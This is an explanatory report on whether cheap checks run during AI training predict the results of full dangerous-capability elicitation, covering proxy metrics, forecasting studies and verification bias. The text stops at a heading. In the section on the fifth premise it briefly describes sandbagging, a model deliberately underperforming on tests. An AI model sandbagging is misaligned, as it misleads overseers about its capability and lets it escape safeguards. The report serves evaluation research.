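# How well cheap in-training checks predict the results of full capability elicitation

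## Checks during training and full capability elicitation

Developers of large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as planning an attack with a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Several developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and they use the tests to find out whether a model has reached one. An in-training check is a small, fast, mostly automated test that a developer runs before the model is finished. Full elicitation is a sustained effort to find the most the model can do, using extra training, software tools, many attempts at each task and expert help. Because a check may take minutes and full elicitation takes days or weeks, developers would like to use checks to decide when they can skip full elicitation.

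### How a model is made

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of the model. The larger has 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. Pretraining for the larger Olmo 3 model used about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Next came midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of better and more specialized material: mathematics,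 code, questions with answers, and some examples of instructions and written-out reasoning. The term "midtraining" has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and later training on particular tasks. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, then increased the amount of text Olmo 3 can process at once.

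The result is a base model, a model trained so far only to predict text. (The label is a little loose for Olmo 3, because its midtraining data includes instructions.) A base model continues the text it is given, so it could plausibly follow an exam question with either the answer or the next question.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good responses. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, this step teaches the model to follow requests, produce a final answer, call tools and keep up a conversation. Olmo 3 then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program scores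 the attempts, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

To work as an agent, a model also needs a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but it can determine whether the model looks competent or helpless.

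Throughout these stages, the training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, a manual for one such program, explains that checkpoints let developers resume a stopped run from the last copy and pick the best version afterwards. The spacing depends on the stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained a small predecessor of Olmo 3 from the end of pretraining onward, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 weight updates in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in preference training and every 200 in reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 itself, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints from before post-training, starting at step zero. A finished model can also combine more than one series of checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues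 ran midtraining for the larger Olmo 3 twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights.

### Kinds of in-training check

Checkpoints can be tested automatically once they are saved. LMMs-Engine's *Asynchronous Checkpoint Evaluation During Training* describes a set-up in which each save sends a job to a separate evaluation server, and a background process collects the scores and records them under the corresponding training step. These jobs vary widely in how much compute they use and in what they require of the model.

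The training software already computes training loss, so using it as a check takes no extra computation. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in a batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and the model only has to predict text. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide by Hugging Face, a company that trains open models, lists ways the loss can mislead. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, so the lower loss is little evidence of greater ability. Losses also can't be compared if the software splits text into tokens differently. And a change in mathematical skill may not show up in the average.

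A more pointed check looks at the probability that the model gives to one correct answer. For *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing chosen knowledge during pretraining, the evaluators fed in a question followed by the word "Answer" and computed the negative log-probability of the right answer, averaged over its tokens. They showed the model no options and no worked examples. Ettinger and colleagues divide by the length of the answer in bytes instead, which gives a figure in bits per byte:

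bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) ÷ number of bytes in the answer

If a model gives a five-byte answer a probability of 1/32, encoding the answer takes five bits, or one bit per byte. Computing this figure takes only one pass over the text, because the model can score every token of a given answer at once. The figure can also improve long before the model would write the answer unprompted, so it is a popular proxy metric, a low-compute measurement that evaluators use in place of the capability they care about. But it doesn't account for how probable each wrong answer is, so it can improve even while the model gives some wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

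Scores on multiple-choice questions also depend on the wrong answers. Evaluators can ask these questions in two forms. In the cloze form, they score the full text of each option, as above, and count the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability after adjusting for length. In the letter form, they list the options in the prompt as A, B, C and D, and the model has to produce the correct letter. With four options, random guessing scores about 25% in either form, so differences between scores near that level mean little.

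Other checks require the model to write a short answer. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, count the passes through the model that each kind of check needs: one to score a correct answer, one for each option in a cloze question, and one for each token the model writes. An answer with its working can run to hundreds of tokens, so written answers need by far the most passes. The model also has to reach the answer, stop in a sensible place and put the result where the grading program can find it. Developers usually run such tests only rarely during training, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*.

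Short agent tasks take the most resources of the common checks. The model has to issue commands in the right syntax, read the output and recover from its own mistakes over many steps, and the evaluator has to supply a scaffold and a contained computer. In practice, developers mostly wait until after supervised fine-tuning to run them. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, after supervised fine-tuning and again at steps 10, 15 and 20 of reinforcement learning. It also used Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 command-line tasks, so a single lucky or unlucky task moves the score by more than a percentage point.

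A base model can do badly on several of these checks because of format alone, most clearly when it must answer with a letter. Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, as *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so they typically need worked examples in the prompt before they will answer with a letter, while the cloze form works without any. For example, a checkpoint might give the name of the right enzyme a high probability after "Answer" but give A, B, C and D equal probabilities. In the letter form it would score 25%, the same as a model that has learned no biology. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project on multilingual training data, uses the cloze form because letter-form scores are at chance early in training. Hugging Face likewise uses only the cloze form for small experiments and adds the letter form in the main run. For *OPEN-1B*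 (2026), the evaluators asked many of their questions in both forms and kept the better score.

Rewording of this kind does not help a base model with an agent task. If the model cannot write a valid tool call, it fails at the first step, however well it might have done on later ones.

### What full elicitation adds

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the practice of elicitation, which mostly consists of removing reasons for failure other than inability.

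- **Removal of refusals.** Post-training teaches most models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal scored as a failure looks just like ignorance. Developers therefore keep versions with weaker safety training for testing only.
- **Task-specific fine-tuning.** The evaluators train the model further on the kind of task in question, as someone who had obtained the weights could.
- **Scaffolds.** They give the model tools and a working loop suited to the task, and improve both when the model stumbles over them.
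- **Repeated sampling.** They let the model try many times, or reason for longer on each try.
- **Expert effort.** Specialists write the prompts, read the transcripts and separate a broken tool or a clumsy instruction from a real limit. They may also step in by hand. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions web pages that demand proof of a human visitor, an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test.

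The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a first or light test and its score after full elicitation. In an invented example, a model that solves 12% of a set of tasks with a plain prompt and 45% after full elicitation has a gap of 33 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which credits the idea to the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR and to the UK AI Security Institute, argues that a claim about ability that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. Google DeepMind's paper concedes that there will always be some further way to raise the score, so elicitation is never strictly "full", and that how much effort is appropriate remains an open question. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accordingly treats any developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

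Of the five components, repeated sampling is the easiest to put into numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, the same model scores 5% on pass@1, about 40% on pass@10 (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and about 92% on pass@50.

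The result is different if the 5% is an average over several tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, and the model solves one on 10% of attempts and never solves the other. Pass@10 is then about 33%, and the average cannot exceed 50% however many attempts the model gets. The same low single-attempt score can therefore lead to very different results after repeated sampling, and the score alone does not show which to expect.

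Pass@k also matters only to the extent that someone can tell the successes from the failures. This is easy for a program that either breaks into a server or doesn't, but checking a laboratory protocol may take an expert and weeks of bench work. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that single runs understate what models can do because users can draw several answers and keep the best, but its estimate assumes a perfect judge chooses among them.

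### Why the full procedure cannot follow every checkpoint

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a close assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. At one week each, the 42 checkpoints in the language-acquisition study would take 42 weeks, whereas the larger Olmo 3 went from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning version in about eight weeks. Evaluators would have to repeat much of the work for each checkpoint, including fine-tuning, which changes only one set of weights. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would also need some post-training before an agent test meant anything. For the larger Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning alone, including the search for a good learning rate, used up to 1,024 processors for about two days.

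So developers use lightweight checks during training, which the Forum calls leading indicators, to help identify which models need closer assessment. Many of these checks began as tools for catching faults, which only requires showing that something looks odd compared with an earlier model. When Hugging Face trained its SmolLM3 model, the loss curve looked fine, but at around one trillion tokens the benchmark scores had fallen behind those of a smaller predecessor at the same point. The team traced the lag to a bug and restarted the run.

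The same scores must be much more reliable to justify deciding that a model needs no full assessment. The checkpoint still has training ahead of it, and the check leaves out most of what full elicitation would add. The Forum describes extrapolating from early snapshots to final capabilities as challenging. A wrong decision results in a missed capability, where a model passes as safe although full elicitation would have put it above the threshold. Developers therefore need to know when a low score on an in-training check justifies skipping full elicitation or postponing it until later in training.

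## What a low early score would have to show

Some safety policies already let a developer stop testing after a low score. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), each covered model first takes a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model stays below those scores, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the policy. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the leading ones, has them publish "early warning thresholds", scores below which they feel confident that a model has not reached a hazardous level.

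OpenAI runs its tests mainly before release, when the weights are close to final. A low score in the middle of training needs a longer argument to support it, because the weights are further from final.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose a checkpoint scores below the cut-off, the score above which the developer would run a full assessment. The case for waiting goes like this:

1. The score on the in-training check tracks the capability that full elicitation would later measure.
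2. The model will make no sudden gain before the next check.
3. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning will change the model's performance by an amount the developer can foresee.
4. Agent tools will also change it by a foreseeable amount.
5. Intensive effort can add only a bounded amount on top, and the model is not underperforming on the check.

Therefore the model would stay below the capability threshold even under full elicitation, at least until the next check, and full elicitation can wait until then.

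This list is based on *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which sets out the assumptions a developer needs to conclude from a model's poor test result that the model is not dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify every assumption, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

Here is how the premises work together, using invented numbers. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a fully elicited test, and the early score implies that the checkpoint would get 15 today with a plain prompt. If training before the next check can add at most 5 points, post-training 10, tools 10 and expert effort 8, the total is 48 and the developer can wait. Each figure has to be an upper limit, since a model can easily gain more than the average. If any one of them were three points too low, the correct total would be over the threshold.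 The gains also may not simply add up. For instance, tools that add nothing before post-training may add a great deal after it.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for Premise 1 to hold, success on the cheap task has to be necessary for success on the dangerous one. A statistical association is not enough, because if the model could do the harm by some other route, failure on the cheap task would be weak evidence of safety. Checkpoints also tend to understate what a finished model could do. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models fully trained on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints consistently did worse. Unlike the checkpoints, the finished models had completed their learning-rate schedule, which normally shrinks the weight updates towards the end of a run.

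For premise 2, developers look for precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found an internal precursor of a very simple skill, copying repeated sequences, in several families of small open models. In one family, the precursor was present at 8 billion training tokens and the skill at 12 billion. This is encouraging, but copying is much simpler than planning a cyberattack. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet show that a given precursor must come first, or that it will come early enough for a developer to notice.

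The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured which problems improved in separate post-training runs of the same base model. Between checkpoints from different families of runs, the median correlation of the gains was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another, so the gains in an earlier run only partly predict those in the next.

Agent tools can produce larger unexpected gains. Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), notes that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one security benchmark, and 71% after another team built it a better scaffold. A developer relying on premise 4 would have had to foresee that fourteenfold rise. One response is to measure agent skills earlier, as *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) did on nine unfinished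 checkpoints.

Premise 5 is the most disputed. Elicitation gives only a lower bound on capability, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of behaviour cannot establish an upper bound at all. Taken strictly, that would rule out every argument from a low score, including one based on full elicitation. But part of the premise can still hold under their distinction between misuse by people and a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and they may have advantages such as versions of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if a well-funded attacker steals the weights. For a model acting on its own, no human attacker's ability sets the limit, and the model might deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy for that case is to use elicitation that overcomes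 the sandbagging or to replace the measured score with a cautious upper estimate.

The argument depends on all five premises, so moderate confidence in each is not enough. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 59% (0.9⁵). This calculation overstates the danger for a very weak model, which could gain far more than expected and still be below the threshold. The argument is therefore stronger the further a model is below the threshold.

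### Three senses of "predict"

A claim that early scores predict later ones can mean that they rank models correctly, that they give the right later score, or that they put each model on the right side of a threshold. Researchers measure these separately.

For order, the usual measure is the Spearman rank correlation. The researcher ranks the models by early score and again by later score, and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks. With n models and no ties,

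ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For the later score itself, researchers often use the root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the score and penalizes large mistakes heavily:

RMSE = √(Σ(forecast score − actual score)² ÷ n)

A method can be accurate enough for comparing versions of an agent but not for publishing a score. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of an agent's attempt whether the attempt will succeed, so that evaluators can stop it early. Stopping early shifts measured success rates by about one to two percentage points. That matters little for such comparisons, but the paper recommends complete runs for any score that a developer means to publish.

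For the side of the threshold, call a model "flagged" if its early score reaches the cut-off and "cleared" if it does not. Three proportions then describe the check:

- **Sensitivity** = flagged models above the threshold ÷ all models above the threshold
- **Specificity** = cleared models below the threshold ÷ all models below the threshold
- **Negative predictive value** = cleared models below the threshold ÷ all cleared models

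"Above the threshold" here means above it after full elicitation. A missed capability lowers both sensitivity and negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared models that really are below the threshold. Negative predictive value can be high simply because dangerous models are rare, even though it seems to answer the developer's question directly. If 95 models in 100 are below the threshold, a check that clears every model has a negative predictive value of 95% and a sensitivity of zero. The choice of cut-off also has to take account of how much harm a miss would do.

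### Four checkpoints and one miss

This example uses four invented checkpoints and a capability threshold of 50. The last two columns of the table give forecasts from two simple rules, one that multiplies the early score by five and one that multiplies it by seven.

| Checkpoint | Early score | After full elicitation | Forecast (×5) | Forecast (×7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
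| B | 5 | 31 | 25 | 35 |
| C | 9 | 52 | 45 | 63 |
| D | 14 | 71 | 70 | 98 |

The order is the same before and after, so every d is zero and the rank correlation is 1. With a cut-off of 10, though, the developer runs the full assessment only on D. C is exempt because its early score is 9, but it would have scored 52 under full elicitation. Sensitivity is one in two, specificity is two in two, and negative predictive value is two in three.

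A smaller forecast error doesn't guarantee the right decision either. Multiplying by five gives a root mean squared error of about 6.8 points but puts C on the wrong side of 50. Multiplying by seven puts all four on the right side, even though its error is about 15 points, mostly because its forecast for D is far too high.

A cut-off of 7 would have caught C, but the developer could only learn that by fully eliciting C, not from the early scores or their order. If the four checkpoints had reached 55, 60, 70 and 80 instead, the rank correlation would still be 1, but all four would be over the threshold. Someone who chooses a cut-off after seeing the results can often find one that fits them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to agree on capability thresholds while designing a test, and it makes sense to set cut-offs in advance too. The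 paper also suggests including tasks somewhat easier than the threshold, to show how close a model is getting.

### Why high correlations do not settle the question

Correlations also depend heavily on which models a study includes. Almost any sensible test can tell a very weak model from a very strong one, so a wide range of models tends to produce a high correlation even if the test is poor at ranking models of similar ability. *No Second Run* (2026) ranked checkpoints by their base-model scores and by their results after a little supervised fine-tuning. The rank correlation was 0.796 among 13 checkpoints from early in training and 0.438 among 10 later ones. The early group got two passes through the fine-tuning data and the later group got one, so the range of ability may not explain the whole difference. A developer who saw only the higher figure would still have put too much trust in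 the base-model scores of the later checkpoints.

A safety decision depends most on models near the threshold, and a correlation gives them no special weight. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) more usefully treats the chance of detection as a function of how severe the danger is. A check might catch nearly every model far above a threshold but miss half of those just above it. A single overall sensitivity figure would hide that difference, and a correlation would hide it even more.

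The "later score" in a published study is often another benchmark result or a score after light fine-tuning. A high correlation with such a score supports premise 1, and perhaps part of premise 3, but gives little evidence about tools or expert effort.

### How selective testing hides misses

A developer usually can't estimate sensitivity reliably from its own records, because it will have run full elicitation only on the models that reached the cut-off. Its count of dangerous models therefore leaves out any that scored below the cut-off.

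Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above some level, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about how many men below that level have cancer. The problem is easy to overlook, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

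Suppose a developer has checked 100 models, and the truth is as follows:

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then fully elicited | 8 | 12 |
| Cleared, never fully elicited | 4 | 76 |

The check flagged 8 of the 12 dangerous models, so its true sensitivity is 67%. But the developer knows about only those eight, so the apparent sensitivity is 100%. The check also cleared 76 of the 88 safe models, so its true specificity is 86%. If the developer leaves out the models it never fully tested, the only safe models in its records are the 12 false alarms, and the apparent specificity is zero. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same pair of errors in medicine. If the developer instead assumes that every cleared model was safe, its estimate of specificity is about right, but it still overlooks the four dangerous models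 that the check cleared.

Early tests' correct warnings are more likely to be recorded than their misses, as OpenAI's Astra model illustrates. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out its Critical level, the higher of its two capability thresholds for hacking. After further testing, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet that level, so the early tests count as a success. An equally capable model with weak preliminary results might never have been tested further, and the miss would have gone unrecorded. OpenAI's framework does call for periodic in-depth assessments to validate the automated tests, but it largely leaves the advisory group to decide which models get them.

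The solution is to collect paired data, with both an early score and a full-elicitation result for every model, regardless of the early score. *Optimal cut-off criteria for duplex ultrasound for the diagnosis of restenosis* sets this rule for a study of narrowed arteries, in which every patient has both the ultrasound and the reference test. For AI models, each checkpoint's early score should be paired with full-elicitation results for both that checkpoint and the finished model, because the argument for waiting also covers the remaining training. The elicitation team should work just as hard on low-scoring models as on high-scoring ones, preferably without knowing their early scores.

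Giving models with low early scores a lighter test would bring the problem back. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the reference test, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74. A lighter test of AI models would tend to miss the abilities that take effort to bring out.

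If full elicitation of every model costs too much, the developer can fully elicit a random sample of the low scorers and use the result to estimate the total number of misses. In the example above, it might sample 20 of the 80 cleared models. It would find one of the four misses on average, but it would have a 31% chance of finding none, and could then wrongly conclude that the check misses nothing. Unlike doctors, developers can keep old checkpoints and retest them years later with better methods.

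Sensitivity also can't be estimated without models above the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so before September 2026 the company had no confirmed case to test a check for that level on. Developers can get more cases by studying a lower threshold that many models have already crossed, but then they have to assume the check works equally well at the higher threshold.

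## Forecasting later scores from training loss and token probabilities

Premise 1 is that an in-training check tracks fully elicited capability. Researchers can test this most easily by using ordinary benchmark scores as the later measurement, because they can collect those scores for hundreds of models. If early measurements could not forecast ordinary scores, they probably could not forecast elicited scores either.

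### From compute to loss to accuracy

A common method makes the forecast in two steps, from training compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used these equations:

L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In the first equation, C is the compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α set how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The second equation is an S-shaped curve. Accuracy starts near b, the score for guessing, and rises by up to a as the loss falls past L₀. The constant k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. Researchers fit the constants to results from models they have already tested, then put in the compute of the model they want to forecast. Some use the loss on general text, and others use the loss on the benchmark's correct answers.

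Suppose the loss is 0.6 ÷ C^0.15 + 0.5, where C is in multiples of a small model's compute, and take a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −10 and L₀ = 0.8 in the second equation. All these constants are invented. The small model has a loss of 1.1 and an accuracy of about 29% on four-option questions, barely better than guessing. A model with 100 times the compute should have a loss of 0.80 and an accuracy of 62%. If its loss turned out to be 0.75, its accuracy would be 72%, because the curve is steep enough there for a small change in loss to change the score a lot.

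The first step also takes more work than it seems. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to forecast the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. With only four combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) per model size, they could see no trend. The forecast became accurate only when they tried 256 combinations and kept the best. Letting the learning rate fall towards the end of each run cut the squared error by 98%.

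Unfinished checkpoints come before that fall, so Magnusson and colleagues fitted their first equation only to finished runs. A developer partway through one large run therefore needs either a set of finished small models or a method that works on unfinished checkpoints.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Because training loss is an average, a gain in one skill may barely change it. If a model becomes eight times as likely to predict each of ten technical terms in a 1,000-token passage, its average loss falls by 0.03 bits. The average falls by the same amount if each of the other 990 tokens becomes about 2% more probable. The loss curve would look the same in both cases, even though the first change could matter a great deal for a chemistry test and the second hardly at all.

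How well loss predicts capability depends heavily on the training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same, even if they differ in size or architecture. This supports in-training checks, since checkpoints from one run mostly share their data. The finding supports these checks less once the developer changes the data mixture, as the Allen Institute did when Olmo 3 moved into midtraining.

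The relationship between loss and test scores also depends on the text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question-answering. For the same models and test scores, the RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4's web text, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages.

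A model can even get worse at a task while its loss keeps falling. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) cite work on machine translation in which this happened, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

The second step of the forecast assumes that accuracy follows a smooth curve as the loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed such a curve on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose suddenly, which researchers call emergence.

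The paper sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves. It did not make a forecast for each task and check it against a larger model, so the 39% is not quite the share of forecasts that succeed, though it is sometimes read that way. Still, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate when a task lacks a steady curve.

The shape of the curve can also differ between studies of the same benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in another that used a different architecture, different prompts and a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The paper recommends verifying the curve in one's own set-up, which for a safety check would mean plotting it for the developer's own earlier models on the same test.

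### Forecasting the order of models

Ranking models is easier than forecasting their scores. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 collections of training text, 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. They measured how often small models trained on two collections ranked in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models trained on them, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. With 150-million-parameter models, the order matched for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the same compute, none of eight versions of the two-step forecast did better than ranking the small models.

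In their experiments, unfinished checkpoints predicted the ranking of the collections as well as finished smaller models that had used the same compute. The probability of the correct answer was often a better early measure than accuracy. On two sets of programming problems, ranking the collections by small models' accuracy did no better than chance, but ranking them by probability put about 80% of pairs in the right order. As the models approached full size, accuracy became a better predictor than raw probability. On two math benchmarks, neither measure did much better than chance.

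Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tried to fix the problem with reasoning tasks. Their method, rBridge, measures how well a small model predicts a worked solution written by a leading model, weighting each token by its importance to the task. They report ranking training datasets with less than a hundredth of the compute used by the best earlier method, and used models of at most 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of models with up to 32 billion.

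### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

Patel and colleagues developed this idea further. They reason that a model too weak to solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given them. The evaluators take a solution written by a human expert or a strong model, then run the problem and solution through the tested model in a single forward pass, without generating any text. For each of the last 1,000 tokens of the solution, they compare the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token with the token that actually appears in the solution.

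They calculate ten statistics at each token. One is the ordinary loss, and four record whether the expert's token was among the model's top one, two, three or five predictions. Two more are the rank of the expert's token and the reciprocal of that rank. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability. The margin is the gap in probability between the model's top prediction and the expert's token, and "wrong-confidence" is the probability of the top prediction when it was wrong.

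Some tokens matter more than others, so the evaluators average each statistic in eight ways. They can weight all tokens equally, or by the probability the model gave the expert's token, or by one minus that probability. They can also weight by entropy or its opposite, by how common the token is or its opposite, or by how close the token's loss is to the average. Ten statistics and eight weightings make 80 proxy metrics, each with the same form:

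proxy = Σ(weight × statistic) ÷ Σ(weight)

The evaluators then average the result over all the problems in the benchmark.

For example, suppose a solution has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the last is not among its top three predictions. With equal weights, top-three accuracy is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Weighting each token by one minus its probability puts more weight on the last token, to which the model gave a low probability. The weights are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the weighted accuracy is 0.3 ÷ 1.2, or 0.25.

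Patel and colleagues calculated all 80 in less than five minutes per evaluation, while having a model write answers to 100 problems took about two hours.

#### Ranking 18 finished models

They first ranked 18 reasoning models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in math, science, programming and professional knowledge. To avoid choosing a proxy based on the same scores it was meant to predict, they selected proxies on four benchmarks and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 15 possible test pairs. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.36 for loss on web text, 0.33 for rBridge, 0.54 for a single proxy and 0.81 for a weighted combination of the full set of proxies.

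That is a large improvement, but the test was in some respects easier than the problem a developer faces. The researchers tested the combination on new benchmarks, but they had already used a random 60% of the 18 models to select it. The models also varied more than a hundredfold in size, which probably raised the correlation. All were finished models, so the experiment tested comparisons between models rather than forecasts of later scores within a training run.

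#### Ranking training data with tiny models

Next they used the *DataDecide* models to rank the 25 collections of training text. One proxy, top-five accuracy weighted towards common tokens, ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly using about 1/100,000 of the large model's training compute. Matching that accuracy with the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy. They say they chose among the 80 proxies after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might get less accurate rankings.

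#### Looking ahead within one run

The third experiment is closest to an in-training check. It used the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. They compared a forecast from the best proxy with one from loss on web text and one from compute alone. This time they chose each proxy fairly, by fitting it to the first half of the early checkpoints and testing its forecasts on the second half.

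The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points, with the smallest in each row in bold.

| Benchmark | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | **0.3** | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | **0.1** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | **0.4** | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| WinoGrande | **1.0** | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | **2.2** | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | **1.1** | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | **2.5** | 6.8 |
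| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | **3.4** |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | **0.1** | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | **0.0** |
| Mean | **2.4** | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy's average error was less than half that of the alternatives, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. The paper calls the proxy's forecasts "comparable" on the other five. That is fair for SocialIQA, PIQA and BoolQ, but not for ARC Easy or OpenBookQA, where the proxy was off by about five and seven points and another method was almost exactly right. Each error comes from a single final checkpoint, so the near-perfect results may be partly luck.

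Curves that fit the early checkpoints well did not always forecast later scores well. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, all three curves fit the early checkpoints closely, but two then overestimated later scores by about ten points. For a safety decision, overestimating is better than underestimating, but an average error counts both equally.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts within a run all come from Olmo 3 models of one size and architecture. They did not test agent tasks, open-ended writing or long documents, and they forecast final accuracy only on the easier multiple-choice benchmarks. For the six hard ones, they showed that the proxy itself follows a predictable path over about four times the compute, which is a weaker result. The best proxy for ranking models was different from the best one for ranking data, and the ten forecasts in the table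 used ten different proxies, so a developer would need past results on similar tests to know which to use.

### Noise between neighboring checkpoints

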